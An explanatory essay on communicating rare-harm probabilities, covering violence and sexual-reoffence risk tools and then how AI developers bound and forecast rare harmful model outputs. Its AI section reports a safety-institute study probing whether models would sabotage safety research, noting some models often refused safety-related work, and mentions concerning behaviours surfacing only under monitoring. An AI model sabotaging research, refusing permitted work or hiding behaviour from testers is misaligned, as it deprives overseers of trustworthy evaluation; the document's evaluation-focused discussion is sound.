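# Communicating small probabilities of rare serious harm: risk scores, AI evaluations and misuse estimates

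## What an estimate of a rare harm says, and what it leaves out

Risk communication is a field of research and practice that deals with how experts tell other people how likely a harm is, and what those people then understand and do. Some of its hardest cases involve harms that are both serious and rare. For example, a psychologist tells a parole board that a prisoner has a 1% chance of committing a serious violent offence within the year. An AI developer reports how often a model gave dangerous help in testing, or a researcher estimates the yearly chance that someone uses such a model to start an epidemic. In each case, somebody has to act on the estimate before knowing whether the harm will occur.

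Forensic psychiatry treats mentally ill people who have committed crimes. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) puts violent reoffending among patients who have left secure hospitals at about 4% a year. To use that figure, a reader has to know what counts as reoffending, who the patients were, how long researchers followed them and what happened to them after they left.

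Studies of violence risk mostly count violence that reached official records. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 measured violence through new offences, most often new convictions, and only three used accounts from patients or people who knew them. Nearly all of this research therefore leaves out assaults that nobody reported.

The 4% is also a base rate, meaning how often the harm has occurred in a defined group, called the reference class, over a defined period, before anyone knows anything about the individual case. In the reviewed studies, 88% of the participants were men, and every study took place in a high-income country, so such figures are weak evidence about a woman leaving a hospital in Nairobi. Speaker and listener can also have different reference classes in mind without noticing. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher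 and colleagues, 2013) describes a doctor who warns of a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem on the antidepressant fluoxetine. The doctor means the share of patients who will have a problem, but some patients think the figure refers to the share of their own sexual encounters.

The meaning of a risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* that a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. Even when the period is stated, estimates can be hard to reconcile. Ogonah and colleagues also report that about 12% of former forensic patients are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years, whereas a rate of 4% a year would come to just under 8% over that time. The two figures come from different studies, and readers can't tell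 from the percentages alone whether differences in the patients, the definitions or the follow-up explain the gap.

The conditions behind an estimate are the easiest thing to leave out. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, credits a group at the University of Pittsburgh with including them in the estimate, giving one probability of violence if the patient stays sober and another if he does not. A probability that assumes a stated condition is called a conditional forecast. Figures that look unconditional usually depend on conditions too, such as the patient's level of supervision, and a change in supervision can make the old figure wrong.

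### One tool, two true descriptions

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 will commit a serious offence over the next two years. A risk tool scores everyone and flags those above a certain score. It flags 70 of the 100 future offenders, but also wrongly flags 990 (10%) of the other 9,900 people.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 990 | 1,060 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,910 | 8,940 |
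| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,060 people the tool flags, 70 offend, or 6.6%. This percentage is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the harm occurs. The other 990 are false positives, cases the tool flags although no harm follows. Of the 8,940 people the tool does not flag, 30 offend, or about 0.34%.

These percentages are absolute risks: the probability itself, 6.6 in 100 over two years. Relative risk is one probability divided by another, here 6.6% divided by 0.34%, which comes to about 20. (The choice of comparison matters. Set against the whole group's 1%, the flagged people are only 6.6 times as risky.)

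An official could therefore announce that people flagged by the tool are 20 times as likely as others to commit a serious offence, and a defence lawyer could reply that about 93% of the flagged people won't commit one. Both are reading the same table correctly. Someone who hears only the official will probably want the flagged people locked up, or at least watched, while someone who hears only the lawyer will wonder why anyone uses the tool. Neither listener has enough information, because the ratio of 20 doesn't show how rare the offence is, and the 93% doesn't show how much rarer it is among people who aren't flagged.

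The lawyer's figure owes a great deal to the base rate. The number of false positives for each true one is

(1 − base rate) × (share of harmless people flagged) ÷ (base rate × share of offenders flagged),

which here is 0.99 × 0.10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70), or about 14. Now give the same tool to a group in which 2,000 of the 10,000 will offend. It catches 1,400 of them and wrongly flags 800 others, so that 64% of flagged people offend. The tool's error rates have not changed at all. The relative risk, oddly, has fallen, from about 20 to about 8, because the people without a flag are now much more dangerous too.

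This argument is an old one in law. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) imagined a test that separates future killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy, in a population where one person in 1,000 will kill. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 killers and 4,995 people who will never kill anyone, or about 53 non-killers for every killer. They concluded that nobody could justify confining everyone the test flagged. They made the same point about relative risk, noting that if killing were five times as common among paranoid people as among others, confining every paranoid person would still mean confining 199 who would not kill for each one who would.

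Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, does nearly the same calculation but reaches a different conclusion. His example is an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and stays silent for 90% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms are false. Yet nobody thinks the detector is useless, because a false alarm delays a passenger by a minute, while a missed gun could lead to the deaths of everyone on a plane. In civil commitment (confinement in a hospital without a criminal conviction), a false positive can keep a person confined for years. A low positive predictive value is therefore not enough reason to reject a tool, and how much it matters depends on what happens to the people the tool flags.

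Simple accuracy does not solve this problem. The tool in the table classifies 8,980 of 10,000 people correctly, or 89.8%. A rule that flags nobody classifies 99% correctly but catches no offenders.

### Ranking people and stating probabilities

Researchers who want a measure of a tool's performance that does not depend on the base rate mostly use the area under the curve, or AUC. Mossman describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen violent person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen nonviolent one. A perfect tool scores 1.0 and a coin toss 0.5. If ties count as half, the tool in the table scores 0.80, and it would score the same in the more dangerous group. Most real instruments score lower. When Ogonah and colleagues pooled independent tests of four violence tools, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

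The AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people. Suppose the makers of the imaginary tool attach a stated risk of 30% to every flag and 2% to everyone else. The order of the people is the same and the AUC is still 0.80, but the stated risks are now more than four times too high. Statisticians call the agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens calibration. Weather forecasters are well calibrated. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) cites evidence that when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

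Poor calibration can lead to bad decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, checked on the records of two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. If treatment were offered to anyone with an estimated risk above 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify under the second model, compared with 110 under the first, which was well calibrated. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore mean picking the worse model for this purpose.

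Only one of the 50 validation studies of violence tools that Ogonah and colleagues examined reported calibration, even though courts and hospitals act on the tools' results. Newer statistical methods have not fixed this omission. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that calibration is also the measure most often omitted from studies of machine-learning models in medicine. For most violence tools, then, there is fair evidence that people with higher scores are more often violent, but very little evidence that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to be violent.

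### Chance and ignorance

Even a well-calibrated estimate of 1% involves two kinds of uncertainty. Trevena and colleagues call the randomness of future events aleatory uncertainty, and a lack of the knowledge needed to predict them epistemic uncertainty. The worked example has only aleatory uncertainty, because it stipulates that 100 people in 10,000 will offend. In practice, researchers have to estimate that rate from a sample, and they could report 1% from a large sample or a small one. If they followed 10,000 people and 100 offended, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If they followed 100 people and one offended, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

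More data of the same kind would narrow the wider range but would not show which person in a hundred will offend. Some of what looks like chance, though, can turn out to be predictable with different information. Before anyone used the tool, each of the 10,000 people had the same 1% risk as far as anyone could tell. Afterwards, some had a risk of 6.6% and the rest 0.34%.

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from a group's rate about one member of it. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error around an individual's risk are so wide that the prediction is "virtually meaningless". Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that the margin is wide only because a person either offends or does not, and that the objection, if valid, would rule out applying any empirical risk method to any individual. Skeem and Monahan, who review the dispute, side with Hanson and Howard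 (Monahan discloses an ownership interest in a risk assessment tool). They borrow an analogy from Grove and Meehl, in which a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette may choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. Even though he will play only once, he would be mad to ignore the odds.

The analogy seems to refute the claim that group odds are irrelevant to a single case. It offers less reassurance about the odds themselves, because the prisoner knows how many bullets are in each gun, while a psychologist has to estimate the risk from data on other people, some of it twenty years old and from another country. Skeem and Monahan grant that violence estimates will never be as certain as a count of bullets, and the critics should probably have focused on that uncertainty instead.

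### From "dangerous" to a probability

For much of the twentieth century, courts asked whether a person was dangerous without asking for a number. Steadman recalls that judges wanted a yes or no answer. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* records that in 1969 California made "dangerous to self or others" part of its test for involuntarily committing a mentally disordered person to hospital, and that most states adopted similar language.

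There was almost no evidence on how well psychiatrists predicted dangerousness until a court decision inadvertently produced some. In 1966, after the Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold*, New York moved 967 patients out of maximum-security hospitals into ordinary ones, and later into the community. Two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. Steadman and his colleagues followed the patients and found roughly four who were not assaultive for each one who was, though others contested this conclusion, sometimes hotly. In 1974 a task force of the American Psychiatric Association declared that psychiatric expertise in predicting dangerousness "is not established". A 1972 Wisconsin case had made dangerousness the sole ground for commitment, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told Steadman that they had fought for that standard partly because they knew no evidence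 could meet it.

In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan concluded from the early studies that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of three predictions of violence. A Supreme Court justice cited the finding in a dissent within two years. But "one in three" is a positive predictive value, with all the weaknesses of the lawyer's 93%. Mossman re-analysed one of the studies behind it, by Kozol and colleagues. Of the 49 people whom clinicians expected to be violent, 35% were, compared with 8% of the 386 whom they expected to be safe. The clinicians had therefore picked out people with about four times the risk of the rest, in a group where only 11% were violent. Across the four early studies Mossman could re-analyse, the average AUC was 0.67. Predictions in two of them were not statistically better than chance, and in the other two they were quite good. Clinicians therefore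 had some skill, which the poor choice of statistic had helped to hide for two decades.

Researchers then stopped treating dangerousness as a trait that a person has or lacks. Steadman and his colleagues split it into risk factors, the type and amount of harm, and a risk level, which is a probability that can change over time. Researchers also turned from clinical judgment to actuarial risk tools, which add up scored risk factors by fixed rules and link each total to the rate of harm observed in a past sample. The case for fixed rules went back to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, and by 1968 Livermore and colleagues (Meehl among them) could cite some sixty studies comparing the two approaches, only one of which clearly favoured the clinician. More than 400 instruments for violence and offending now exist, by Ogonah and colleagues' count. Courts still have to either release a person or keep him,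 and Steadman admitted that he knew of no research on whether judges had changed as much as researchers had.

AI developers now publish similar figures for much the same reason. A company has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before it can see what people do with it, and a bare verdict of "safe" is as hard to defend as "not dangerous" was. Since 2023, several of the largest developers have adopted written policies that tie these decisions to test results. Some of the resulting figures describe the model, such as the share of harmful requests it answers, while others, such as misuse estimates, describe effects in the world. A misuse estimate is a stated probability or expected amount of harm from people using an AI system to cause damage. To interpret any of these figures, a reader needs to know what event it covers, which users or requests make up the group,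 over what period, and which safeguards were switched on. AI developers have nothing comparable to New York's 967 patients. A run of tests without a failure can put an upper limit on how often a model fails, but nobody has a series of past epidemics started with a model's help from which to calculate a base rate.

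## How a risk score for a person becomes a probability

The Static-99R is an actuarial tool that psychologists use with men charged with or convicted of sexual offences. They first calculate a score and then convert it into a probability. An invented case can show the steps.

The tool has ten items, nearly all about the man's criminal record and his victims, and an evaluator scores them from the file. Most items are worth one point, but earlier sexual offences are worth up to three. Men under 35 gain a point for age, those aged 40 to 59 lose one, and those 60 or older lose three, so totals run from −3 to 12. For example, a 45-year-old man whose only conviction is for assaulting a woman he had never met, and who has never lived with a partner for two years, would score 2. He gets one point because the victim was not a relative, one because she was a stranger and one for his relationship history,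 and he loses one for his age.

The evaluator then looks up the score of 2 in the norms, which give the reoffending rates of men whom researchers scored and followed. In the norms that Hanson, Thornton and colleagues published in 2016, about 5.6% of men with this score in routine samples had a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years. In samples of men whom officials had already picked out as high in risk or in need of treatment, the rate for the same score was about 11.3%. The same man's stated risk therefore doubles if the evaluator uses the rate from the second group instead of the first.

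### Which sample, and how many years

*Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism* (Helmus, 2021) reviews what researchers know about turning a risk score into a probability. Helmus, who helped to develop the Static-99R, acknowledges that although the tool ranks men reliably in many settings, the reoffending rate for a given score varies from sample to sample. In 2009 she found that the year of release, the type of offence and the definition of reoffending explained little of this variation. Hanson, Thornton and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that men in the high-risk samples had more dynamic risk factors, which the Static-99R hardly measures. These are problems that can change, such as impulsiveness or poor cooperation with supervision.

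If that is right, the high-risk column suits a man with many such problems. The choice is less clear when the evaluator knows little about a man beyond his score. A prosecution expert can argue that he resembles the preselected men because officials have screened him for confinement, while a defence expert can answer that nobody has assessed him for the problems that made those men worse risks. There is no third column for men preselected as low-risk, because researchers seldom study them.

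Even the overall base rate is uncertain. An often-cited 1998 review found that 13% of 23,393 men reoffended sexually within four to five years. Helmus puts the five-year rate at about 7% in samples closer to the whole population of convicted men, and a Texas study of more than 17,000 men found that police rearrested 4% for a sexual offence within five years. These rates leave out undetected offences, so they may be too low. But crime has been falling, and newer studies suggest that the norms overestimate detected reoffending.

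The probability also depends on the period it covers. Across 20 studies with 7,225 men, 9% had reoffended after five years, 13% after ten, 16% after fifteen and 18% after twenty, with almost no increase after that. After ten to fifteen years without a new sexual offence, most men are no likelier to commit one than people whose criminal records include no sexual offence. If the ratio of 13 to 9 also held for the invented man, his five-year probability of 11.3% would become about 16% over ten years. Two honest experts could therefore give a court 5.6% and 16% for the same score.

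Courts sometimes need a probability of reoffending. By 2015, 20 American states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing them to confine some sexual offenders after their sentences ended, usually on a finding that the man was "likely" to reoffend. In Washington State, "likely" means a probability above 50%. In the routine samples, five-year reoffending rates run from 1% at the lowest Static-99R scores to 53% at the highest, so hardly anyone reaches Washington's threshold unless the evaluator uses a different sample or period, or adds other evidence. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the law's most severe restrictions on liberty depends on these probabilities, which are the least reliable information the tools provide.

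### Who chooses the column

*Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts who carry out these evaluations about how they report the score. Most gave at least one rate from the norms but agreed on little else, and their practices varied with the side they usually worked for. Those who mostly worked for the defence were more likely to favour the routine samples and five-year rates, and to report confidence intervals and the tool's error rates. Those who mostly worked for the prosecution tended to favour the high-risk samples and ten-year rates. Evaluators employed by state agencies reported more like the prosecution's experts, but were also the most likely to say that choosing a comparison group was at least somewhat difficult.

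The survey can't show how this pattern arose. Evaluators may come to favour the side that pays them, or lawyers may hire evaluators whose habits already suit the case. The survey also relies on what experts said they do, which could differ from what they write in their reports. Still, chance and ordinary disagreement about statistics don't easily explain the differences, because nearly all of each group's choices shift the impression of risk in one direction.

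Strict scoring rules seem to limit how far experts' scores favour the side that hired them. Helmus cites a 2013 experiment in which this bias was much smaller for the Static-99R than for the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to the scorer's judgment. The Static-99R manual has detailed rules for scoring a stranger victim, but its guidance can't be as firm on which group of men the person being assessed most resembles.

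A court could ask for the figures from both columns and both periods, with the reasons for preferring one. Using a second tool can also help a little. For decisions as serious as confinement, one research group recommends using the Static-99R with the similar Static-2002R. The evidence broadly favours averaging the results, though researchers have not settled how to do it. Helmus advises evaluators to state absolute probabilities with humility, if at all, and to stay close to the empirical rates without adjusting them by professional judgment.

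### The violence flag before trial

Published rates vary even more for defendants awaiting trial, although these decisions involve shorter periods and far more people, which should make the rates easier to establish. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a tool that the Arnold Foundation, a private charity, introduced in 2012. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), the results are two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court hearing and one for any new arrest, plus a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The flag doesn't come with a probability, so a judge has to find a study to learn what it means.

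Two studies cover Kentucky. The first is the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014). Matthew DeMichele led the later one, and The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports its results. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Model Bond Court Dashboard* (2019) covers Chicago and its suburbs. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* summarises a study of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

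| Place and period | With the flag | Without the flag | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, July–December 2013 | 8.6% | 0.5% | Arrest for a violent crime |
| Kentucky, July 2013–December 2014 | 3% | 1% (all released defendants) | Arrest for a violent crime |
| Harris County, July 2017–December 2019 | 10.2% | 3.6% | Arrest for a violent crime |
| Cook County, October 2017–March 2019 | 1.1% | 0.6% | Charge with one of four violent offences |

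Houston defendants *without* the flag had about three times the recorded rate of Chicago defendants with it. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two places counted, so it is weak evidence that the Houston group was more dangerous.

The Circuit Court of Cook County counted released people only if prosecutors filed a new case against them for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated battery. Its *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report* gives a total of 147 out of 24,504 people released, or 0.6%, for the 15 months to December 2018. When the *Chicago Tribune* added domestic violence, battery and simple assault, the rate rose to about 2.4%, as Austin and Naro-Ware (2020) explain in *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective*. In the court's *Model Bond Court Dashboard* (2023), which covers 83,206 releases up to June 2022, the rate rises from 1.0% for the four offences to 3.4% when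 other offences against people are added.

Those wider counts do not separate flagged and unflagged people. If the wider definition raised both groups' rates by the same factor of three or four, the 1.1% would become roughly 4%, still well below Houston's 10.2%.

The Cook County comparison also involves very few events. The Appeal reported rates up to December 2018 of 1% with the flag and 0.5% without it. Only about 4% of released defendants, or about 1,000 people, had the flag, so the 1% represents about ten people. A 95% confidence interval around ten in 1,000 runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Ten cases are too few to show whether flagged defendants have two or three times the risk of unflagged defendants, or about the same risk. Critics who quoted the 1% as evidence that the flag barely works in Chicago may be right, but the figure isn't enough to show it.

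Limited time at risk also lowers the Cook County figures, because the court stopped counting on a fixed date, when many defendants had not been out for long. In September 2017 the chief judge had told judges to avoid money bail where possible. Austin and Naro-Ware report that defendants released before that order averaged 243 days at risk, and those released after it averaged 154. The rate of new violent charges was 0.7% before the order and 0.6% after. Dividing each rate by its average days at risk seems to show that violence per day rose by about a third. However, Stemen and Olson, in *Dollars and Sense in Cook County*, followed a group from each period until their cases ended or for twelve months, whichever came first, and found that about 3% of each group faced a new violent case, using a broad definition of violence.

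The observed rate also depends on whom judges released, because researchers can count new arrests only among people who are out of jail. The Appeal found that more than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and most of the others had to pay at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring. The flagged people in the court's count were therefore probably the ones who worried judges least, and some of them were under supervision. The rate among all flagged people could be higher, but no one can observe it while the others remain in jail.

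In New Jersey, 14% of released defendants in the highest risk category were rearrested for a violent crime, a higher rate than in Cook County. A New Jersey court official attributed the difference partly to release rates, since his state releases 96% of defendants and Cook County releases 84%. But Kentucky releases only 69% and still reports a higher rearrest rate than Cook County, so release policy can't be the whole explanation.

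### Tracing two figures to their origin

Kentucky's own two results are the strangest pair in the table, since they come from the same courts and overlapping periods. In the Arnold Foundation's data, 6% of released defendants had the flag, so the overall rate of violent arrest was

0.06 × 8.6% + 0.94 × 0.5%,

or just under 1%. DeMichele's study also found an overall rate of 1%. A different definition of violence or a longer follow-up would have changed the overall rate as well as the rate among flagged people. It looks more likely that the two analyses attached the flag to different defendants, perhaps because only a select group of judges was testing it in 2013, or that one of them contains an error.

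The foundation announced that flagged defendants were 17 times as likely as others to be arrested for violence, and Kentucky's courts repeated this in their training materials for years. When The Appeal asked about it, a spokesperson for the courts said that the figure was a mistake. For Kentucky, then, 3% is the safer number. It comes from more than 160,000 defendants, and it implies a relative risk of about three, close to the one in Houston. (The foundation paid for both studies.)

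In *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, published in The Champion, Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods of the American Civil Liberties Union write that police rearrested 8.6% to 11% of flagged people for violence within six months of release. In their notes, they attribute the 8.6% to the Arnold Foundation's report. But the six months in that report are Kentucky's first six months using the tool, from July to December 2013. The rearrests it counts could have happened at any time before a person's case ended, and a few cases were still open when the foundation published the report.

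The 11% in the notes comes from a 2016 New Jersey manual. New Jersey did not adopt the PSA statewide until January 2017, so the figure cannot describe what happened to people released under the new system. Either number could still be the correct rate for some group of defendants. But the phrase "within six months" has no basis in the Kentucky report, and a lawyer who repeated it in court would give the judge a time limit that the study did not use.

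### What carries over from place to place

Like the Static-99R, the PSA's score for any new arrest ranks people by risk, but the same score can correspond to different probabilities in different groups. In Kentucky's first six months with the tool, 3% of released defendants with a score of 1 were arrested again, compared with 23% of those with a score of 6. In New Jersey, the rates were 9% and 53%. At the top score, the rate was 24% in Cook County and 55% in the data researchers used to build the tool. In Kentucky and New Jersey, where figures are available for the full range of scores, defendants with higher scores were arrested again more often, but the rate at a score of 6 was more than twice as high in New Jersey as in Kentucky.

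Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defend these tools for how well they rank defendants by risk. They point out that judges often have only a few minutes for each defendant, and argue that the tools should be compared with a judge's unaided guess. This seems a fair defence of using the scores to sort people, but it gives less support to any particular percentage. Desmarais and colleagues say that typically less than 1% to 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, but the studies that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research summarises found 4.2% in Thurston County and 8.3% in Pierce County, both in Washington State, and 7% in Fulton County, Georgia.

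The remedy is to check a tool where courts use it. In *Public safety assessment*, DeMichele and colleagues studied 164,597 Kentucky cases and judged the assessment's accuracy to be in line with accepted standards in criminal justice, but they also called for local studies. A recent local study, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), covers 4,570 cases in South Dakota. Such studies can reveal poor ranking as well as poor calibration. Policy Research Associates also report that a commonly used pretrial tool did not accurately predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group that earlier validation studies had left out.

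Local rates also go out of date. Some studies have found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so if a court starts sending them, its table will overstate the risk of a missed date until someone recalculates it.

### Does a group's rate say anything about one person?

Hart, Michie and Cooke's claim that individual predictions are "virtually meaningless" rests on a specific calculation. They began with a standard formula, due to Wilson, for the 95% confidence interval around a proportion:

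(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here p is the proportion of people who reoffended and n is the number of people observed. They set n to the group's size for a group and to 1 for an individual. With n set to 1, the interval is about 0.1% to 82% for the invented man's 5.6%, and 0.3% to 84% for the high-risk column's 11.3%. If these intervals described what we know about him, the score and the evaluator's choice of column would hardly matter.

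Going from the group to n = 1 is odd, because the formula assumes that somebody observed n people and counted how many reoffended. Observing one person gives a proportion of 0 or 1, never 0.056. Hart and Cooke later described the procedure as "ad hoc" and tried another. They fitted a regression to data on 90 sex offenders, using four items from a different tool, and calculated an interval for each man's estimated risk. Nearly all the intervals overlapped, even between the low-risk and high-risk groups, and Hart and Cooke concluded that such tools cannot estimate an individual's risk with reasonable precision. This is a more serious test, but 90 men is a small sample for estimating rare behaviour, and a larger one would narrow the intervals.

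Because of this argument, Hart and Cooke questioned whether courts should admit the tools as evidence, and other specialists told clinicians to stop reporting individual estimates.

In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) uses jars of pennies to explain how a risk score becomes a probability. Two sisters inherit nine jars and bet on whether the next coin drawn from a jar will come from the Denver mint, using tickets that pay one dollar if it does. One sister names a price for a ticket and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, so the first gives the other an advantage if she names anything except her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in the jar. After 618 draws, the sisters have a record for every jar. Mossman took the numbers from the data on violent reoffending that Hart, Michie and Cooke had used in their first paper, and each jar represents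 one of the nine risk categories in the assessment tool.

After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister would price a ticket at 17 cents. She knows the jar's true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but that gives her no reason to name a different price. Someone who decided that the draws gave no information about a single penny, and so priced every ticket at 50 cents, would steadily lose money. Risk assessment is usually meant to help someone decide what to do before the outcome is known, and a best estimate is useful for that even when the outcome stays uncertain. Mossman thinks the critics went wrong by treating it as an attempt to predict what one person will do.

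He makes the same point about the critics' own example, a card game that the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Anyone who knows what is in a deck knows that the chance of winning a single game is 75%. The critics also calculated 75%, but with an interval from 12% to 99%, which would suit a player who started out knowing nothing about the cards.

Mossman seems to be right about the statistics, and the confidence-interval argument should not stop anyone from using group data. But his story leaves out the hardest part of the evaluator's job, which is deciding which group a person belongs to. The sisters are told which jar each penny came from before they bet. An evaluator using the Static-99R can't tell from a score of 2 whether a man belongs with the routine sample or the high-risk one. The estimates of 5.6% and 11.3% differ because they use different reference classes, and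 a confidence interval calculated within either sample doesn't account for that difference.

Buskey and Woods argue in The Champion that a defendant has a right to an individual decision about bail, and that jailing someone because he resembles people who offended is unfair in the way racial profiling is. This legal objection could hold even if the group's rate of offending were known exactly. They want prosecutors who seek detention to present specific facts about the defendant, beyond the charge and anything the risk assessment tool has already counted, and to show that no condition of release could reasonably manage the risk.

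## How tests of AI models produce estimates of rare failures

Unlike an evaluator using the Static-99R, a company about to release an AI model has no past outcomes to look up, so it relies on tests. Its staff send the model hundreds or thousands of queries, grade the answers and count the failures. The count of serious failures is often zero.

A count of zero is compatible with a range of failure rates. If the model fails on a share p of queries and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

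(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.299%. There is a shortcut, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The equation then becomes −np = −3, or p = 3/n, which gives 0.3%. (The shortcut is poor for very short tests. After 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.)

If people send the model ten million queries a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 30,000 failures a day. That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since a model that never fails would pass the same test. A model that failed at that rate would still pass about one time in 20. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

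The calculation assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. With 30 clean runs, the upper limit on the sabotage rate would be nearly 10%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1%. The result also depends on what counts as sabotage. Two of the models often refused to engage with safety-related work, and a wider definition might have included some of those refusals.

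### When real queries differ from test queries

The limit of 3/n holds only if the test queries resemble real ones. Suppose one real query in 1,000 uses a trick no tester thought of, and the model fails on a tenth of those. At ten million queries a day, these tricks would cause 1,000 failures a day, and the testers would never see one, however many of their own queries they ran. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, because testers often write queries designed to break a model, and the model will usually fail on those much more often than on ordinary users' queries.

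A test of 1,000 queries can contain fewer than 1,000 independent trials. If testers reword each of 50 requests 20 times, and the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the test gives only as much information as 50 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then nearly 6%.

Some uses are hard to reproduce in any test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a 24-hour review before giving its staff wider access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while it was monitoring staff use, and that long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in a short time. The institute wants control to rely more on staged release and live monitoring. This seems right for failures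 that develop over a long task, because more short queries would not reveal them.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats all passes alike, although some are much closer to failure than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on one try can get a harmful answer on another. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that a test was too small to find.

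They begin by estimating the elicitation probability p of every test query. One way is to sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones. A cheaper way is to take a specific harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model would produce it, which needs only a single pass through the model. They then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which puts probabilities between 0 and 1 on a scale with no limit at either end.

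The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values settle into one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To estimate the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, then convert the result back into a probability:

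ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a, and p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, as it did here from 4 to 3. It falls to 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and to about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals could therefore expect some user among 100,000 to find a query that works about one time in 50.

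Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets, of up to 90,000 queries in most tests and 500,000 in one. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

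| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

The average error, a factor of 50, is large, and individual errors varied widely. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The line through the top ten underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference matters because an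 underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

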